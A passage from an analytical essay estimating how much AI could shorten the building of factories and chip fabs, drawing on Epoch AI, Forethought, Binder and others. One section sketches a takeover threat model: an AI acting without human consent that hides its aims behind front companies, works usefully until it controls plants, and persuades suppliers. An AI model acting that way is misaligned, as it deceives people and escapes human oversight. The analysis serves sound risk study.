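Leading chip fabs have less to gain from this, because machines already move and process the wafers, and people mostly maintain and repair the equipment. Better scheduling might help more. If a trial wafer spends half of its 16 weeks waiting for busy machines, a plant can halve that time by always processing it first. Engineers can already do this for urgent batches, but each urgent batch delays wafers that the plant could sell. An AI might find a schedule that delays them less.

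Chip makers could measure most of this fairly cheaply. A company could randomly assign yield problems to teams with and without an AI, and record how many batches each team needs to solve one. If the teams with AI needed half as many, the assumption behind the 40-month factory would look reasonable. If they needed the same number but spent fewer hours on each batch, the AI would save money without shortening the ramp. Chip makers might not publish the results, though, because they would be commercially valuable and companies rarely publish even their ordinary yields.

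## How far AI could shorten construction, supply and institutional delay

Even if AI designed the hypothetical factory instantly, approval and construction would still take 34 months. AI could shorten that time only if officials decided, builders worked and suppliers delivered faster.

Researchers disagree widely about how much AI could speed up physical production. Jones and Tonetti estimate, in a paper they call very preliminary, that faster growth from automation will make output only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would otherwise be. Others expect a fully automated economy to double every year. Most of these estimates are for whole economies, which can grow fast even while each factory still takes years to build.

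### Robot factories run by people

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that build more robots. Their figures therefore show roughly what money and urgency can achieve without much help from AI.

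Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. Tesla already made cars in California, so that figure includes little time for learning. Denain and Rivière treat 6 to 9 months as the best case in China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual, and two years or more as normal in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant in the United States can take 6 to 10 months. These times are much shorter than those for chip fabs because a robot factory is more like a car factory than a chip fab.

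Denain and Rivière compare yearly multipliers to see how fast output can grow after a sudden rise in demand. A multiplier of 2 means output doubles in a year. The last column of the table shows the later multiplier divided by the earlier one.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
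| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for the most comparable cases, which exclude rubber and drones. But rubber is the case most like industrial catch-up, because the United States had to build the industry from almost nothing. Output grew faster than in any other case, yet building the industry took four years, even with government money and wartime urgency. When output starts near zero, it can grow quickly and still take a long time to reach a useful quantity.

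Most robot parts, such as cameras and batteries, are plentiful. The main exception is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million reducers of the planetary type a year, and the humanoid robot in the study needs six. If no other industry used any, current supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025.

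That limit can rise, because making reducers takes far less precision than making chips and doesn't require a cleanroom. Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, producers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

Even the current limit on robots hardly matters for a single project. A modern fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work, and a robot working around the clock supplies 8,760 hours a year. If each robot hour replaced one human hour, 3,400 to 4,600 robots could do all the construction work on a fab in a year, and half a million could do it for more than a hundred fabs. If the robots worked as well as assumed in the study, a government that made one plant a priority would be unlikely to run short of them, though it could still run short of materials and equipment for them to install.

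### AI that directs people, then robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025) makes the more radical assumption that AI can do all cognitive work. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote it as a rough research note for Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In their scenario, AI at first directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so that it can watch and advise them in real time.

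They estimate this could raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing most workers up to the level of the best would double output, running organizations as well as the best firms would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Multiplied together, these gains come to twelvefold, which they round to ten. They give no date, but say AI direction could in principle spread quite quickly, though regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the speed.

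The threefold gain from better organizations may be too high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reports that in a typical manufacturing industry a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes only about a third of the spread in productivity between plants to things AI could improve, such as management. Replacing the threefold gain with 50 percent lowers the total from twelve to six, and using Binder's adjusted gain of a little over 10 percent lowers it to about four and a half. The two sources may measure productivity differently, but the tenfold figure depends on a generous reading of the evidence.

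It also treats labour as the only limit on output. If a crew learns to install machines twice as fast but deliveries stay the same, it will soon have none left to install. The time saved on a building site therefore depends on how much of the construction time goes to work that people could do faster. If half of the hypothetical factory's 24 months of construction depended on labour, and AI made that half ten times as fast, construction would take a little over 13 months.

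In Forethought's next stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology. The first uses American manufacturing, which adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. That suggests a doubling time of two years, or about one if AI made the same equipment more productive.

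Second, they calculate that a $100,000 humanoid doing $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots in five months would require new factories within weeks, so they raise the estimated doubling time to one to two years. They then lower it to about one year because robot makers would no longer have to pay people for cognitive work.

Forethought's main text gives an estimate of roughly a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years". Forethought treats construction time as a small correction, arguing that determined companies have built very ambitious factories in less than a year. Tesla did this with its Shanghai plant, but chip makers have not come close to building an advanced fab that quickly.

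### The input-output argument for yearly doubling

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AI Frontiers), gets a similar figure from more detailed data. He starts with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and adds the buildings and machines each industry uses and the rate at which they wear out. He then calculates how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if all its output went into expansion.

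Building many more factories would be pointless today because nobody could staff them, and Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce. If AI and robots could do all the work, the economy could build its own workers along with its factories. Binder finds that such an economy, using American production methods of 2017, could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If half the output went to consumption, doubling would take 20 months.

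A simple equation from his series shows why slow construction reduces growth so little. Suppose each dollar of capital produces *k* dollars of new capital a year, and new capital takes *L* years to come into use. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

g = k e^(−gL)

The last factor is there because capital that starts work today comes from investment made *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller. With *k* at 0.69 and no delay, the economy would double every year.

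| Delay before new capital works | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years |
| 6 months | 1.3 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 years | 2.4 years |

With a three-year delay on everything, the economy still doubles in 2.4 years. It can double in less time than any one project takes because many projects are always under way, and each year's batch is larger than the last. But a company in that economy that decided today to build a factory would still wait three years for it. So even if Binder is right about growth, his result does not show that one follower could catch up in a year.

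For a follower, Binder's account of the first years matters more than the eventual growth rate. Today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods but few of the machine tools that robot factories need. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition. With half of output going into investment and a six-month construction delay, electricity output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. The model assumes that full automation is available from the first day and that an ideal planner directs the investment. Binder expects investors to outbid one another for machinery and construction workers during the transition, so a catch-up project begun then would face more competition for equipment than one begun now.

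Jones and Tonetti's estimate is so much lower because of what they call weak links. If production needs every task, the tasks that people still do limit total output, however fast the machines become. Binder thinks the problem is limited. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

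That works only if the workers who move can do the jobs that remain. When TSMC could not find enough people in Arizona to install its advanced machines, the United States had plenty of workers but few with that skill. AI might train such people faster, which would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder's calculation does assume full automation, so it cannot be evidence that full automation will happen.

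### Whether the machines would arrive in time

Equipment deliveries are a harder test for these arguments than construction, because a follower can hire more builders but may have only one equipment supplier. Binder's *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* notes that equipment takes from a few weeks to more than a year to arrive, but assumes an average delay of one month. *Part 3* uses separate figures for different goods, based on how long each takes to make. Customers often wait much longer. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers wait years because earlier orders are filled first.

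Leaving out the queue makes sense for the economy Binder has in mind, where transformer makers would have expanded along with everyone else during a decade of fast growth. It makes much less sense for a follower that orders a transformer at the start of the boom. That follower has to get ahead of other customers, wait for the supplier to build another factory, or find a design that doesn't need that kind of transformer.

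*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* also removes all regulatory time and assumes the fastest building times yet achieved, with robots working around the clock. It still allows the minimum time physically needed for concrete to harden, furnace linings to cure, and a new fab to raise its yield.

Chips are the most doubtful case. A reader of *Part 1* commented that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle, because the industry is complex and its lead times are long. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger industry can make up for long lead times. He conceded that his data might obscure the problem by grouping chips into a broader sector. ASML's current plans would raise its output of EUV machines by about 30 percent a year, enough to double it in 2.6 years. Demand from a fully automated economy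 would be much stronger, but ASML's suppliers would still need months to make each mirror.

Deliveries can limit how much time AI saves on the hypothetical factory. With instant design and half as many learning cycles, the factory takes 40 months. If AI also halves approval from 10 months to 5 and construction from 24 to 12, the total falls to 23 months, including 6 for the ramp. The last column of the table also accounts for the machine that arrives 28 months after approval.

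| What AI shortens besides design and the ramp | Total months | Total months with the slow machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 40 | 44 |
| Approval, by half | 35 | 39 |
| Construction, by half | 28 | 44 |
| Approval and construction, by half | 23 | 39 |
| Both, and the machine comes in 14 months | 23 | 25 |

Halving construction time saves 12 months if the machines are ready, but nothing if one of them is late. The 23-month figure therefore depends mostly on the assumption that every machine arrives by the time the building is finished. The argument for yearly doubling rests mainly on full automation, which helps a single project much less if a supplier's order book is full.

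The two halvings are less ambitious than they sound because, by Exyte's estimates, approval and construction already take half as many months for a fab in Taiwan as for one in the United States, without advanced AI. A follower in a slow country can therefore save a good deal of time without a new, faster way to build. One that already builds as fast as Taiwan may find it much harder to halve the time again.

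### An AI with a government or large company behind it

A government can remove much of the institutional delay by giving one project priority. Stalin's committee did this for the atomic bomb, and Kumamoto's officials did it on a smaller scale for TSMC. If a government had already given a project priority, an AI working on it would not have to persuade anyone to work faster. It could prepare the applications, check them for mistakes and plan the work, while officials kept the power of approval.

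Suppliers can also deliver sooner by giving an order priority, as happened with Lonza's equipment, and this sometimes saves more time than better engineering could. Suppose the slow machine in the example takes six months to make, and the order spends the other 22 months in a queue. If the supplier puts the order first, the machine arrives in month 11, before the building is ready in month 17, and the factory reaches volume in 23 months after all.

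But moving one project up the queue delays another customer's machine, so a country can speed up a few factories this way but not a whole industry. Until suppliers expand, the first weapons plant or fab might be built very quickly and the tenth much more slowly.

A large company can pay for night shifts and make promises to suppliers, but it cannot waive a permit requirement, and it may not be able to keep paying. Running the fab better would not have shortened the 33 months Samsung spent waiting for memory prices to recover, unless an AI had found a more profitable product to make there.

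Backing does not guarantee good management either. Forethought expects AI to run organizations much better than most people do, which would help with the failures Jacques Hymans describes in his study of nuclear projects. An AI manager could have told Hussein Kamel without fear how long the Iraqi machine needed, but such advice helps only if the person in charge takes it. Rulers who punish people for bad news have reason to distrust an AI manager, because they cannot punish it.

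### An AI that acts without human consent

An AI acting without human consent would at first have no legal way to hold money, own a site or sign a contract. It would need people to do most of these things for it, knowingly or not. Suppliers of rare equipment know their few customers and often install and maintain the machines themselves. A large plant is also hard to hide, and someone has to approve its power connection.

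This could make the institutional part longer than it is for an ordinary company. Suppose the AI still designs the hypothetical factory instantly and halves both construction and the ramp, so that these stages take 18 months. If finding money, a site and suppliers took 34 months instead of 10, the total would again be 52 months, and the AI would have no advantage. If the AI could not speed up construction, it would lose its advantage once finding them took 22 months.

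Secrecy also lengthens the other parts of the delay, as it did in Iraq's nuclear programme. A hidden AI might have to use second-hand machines instead of the best ones, or spread its work over several small sites. But it would be better than Iraq's scientists at working out alternatives.

Starting small adds delay even when growth is fast. If capital doubles every year, an AI that begins with a thousandth of the resources needs about ten more years to reach the same size. Binder's *Part 2* compares less extreme cases, using a simple model of investment in an automated sector. Total output doubles in about five years if the sector receives 13 percent of GDP, and in about twelve if it receives 0.1 percent. Even 0.1 percent of American GDP is tens of billions of dollars a year, far more than an AI could easily raise in secret.

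By hiding its aims, the AI may be able to get consent that people would otherwise refuse. It could use a front company with a plausible product to apply for permits and order machines, and would then face mostly the same institutional delays as any other company. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* suggests that a superintelligent AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. Alternatively, the AI could do useful work for a government or company until it controlled the plants it needed. Forethought notes that many routes to an AI takeover involve control of new physical infrastructure.

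None of the catch-up cases involves an AI acting without consent, so the estimates here are much weaker than those for construction. HSMC ran out of money even with a local government behind it, which hints at the difficulty. An AI without consent would have to keep hundreds of suppliers and workers cooperating for years, and any of them might ask who the customer was. If the AI could persuade people far better than any human fraudster, keeping their cooperation might not delay it for long.

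### Slow institutions and competition between states

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that institutions will slow AI's effects even if the technology improves quickly. They say many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so more capable AI does not remove them. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious to everyone. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made efficient, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place.

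In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories, which required changes to how firms organized their work. Industrial robots also spread slowly among American firms, although any firm could buy them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about how a technology spreads through a society, which requires many organizations to change. A catch-up project needs only one determined builder and the officials and suppliers it deals with. Their argument is therefore a good reason to expect the average follower to be slow, but a weaker reason to expect the fastest follower to be slow. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself.

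AI Futures Project also replies that the most aggressive adopters, meaning AI companies, governments and armed forces, will set the pace. It cites how quickly doctors and lawyers took up chatbots without waiting for their institutions. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* likewise says that AI has spread extraordinarily fast, without the roadblocks people expected. But a fab takes far longer to put into use than a chatbot, which a doctor can start using in a minute. AI Futures Project accepts that industry has more barriers, especially where AI needs new robots and rebuilt factories, though it does not think they are insurmountable.

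Binder replies that slow adoption can only delay an industrial explosion, and that competition would defeat attempts to prevent it. If one American state banned the robots, its neighbours would build the factories. If the United States gave up the robots and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. With output doubling every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. He might add that permits affect his growth rate only moderately. The equation above implies that two extra years on every project would lengthen the doubling time from one year to two.

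The reply is persuasive that somebody would build the factories, but less persuasive about how soon. A strong motive was not enough for most of the nuclear projects that began after 1970. Some people think dictatorships would do better in an industrial race than they did in those projects. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage, and whether they could lose the race to advanced AI but win the industrial one. The speed of permits and construction in China is some evidence for such an advantage. Hymans's history is evidence against it, because rulers who had the power to override anyone used it on their own engineers.

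Competition between states can also lengthen the delay. When a government fears a rival, it will approve its own factories faster, but it will also try to stop the rival from buying machines. Export controls have delayed China's use of EUV lithography despite its government's funding and urgency. If AI helped both sides build faster, each would have a stronger reason to block the other's supplies.
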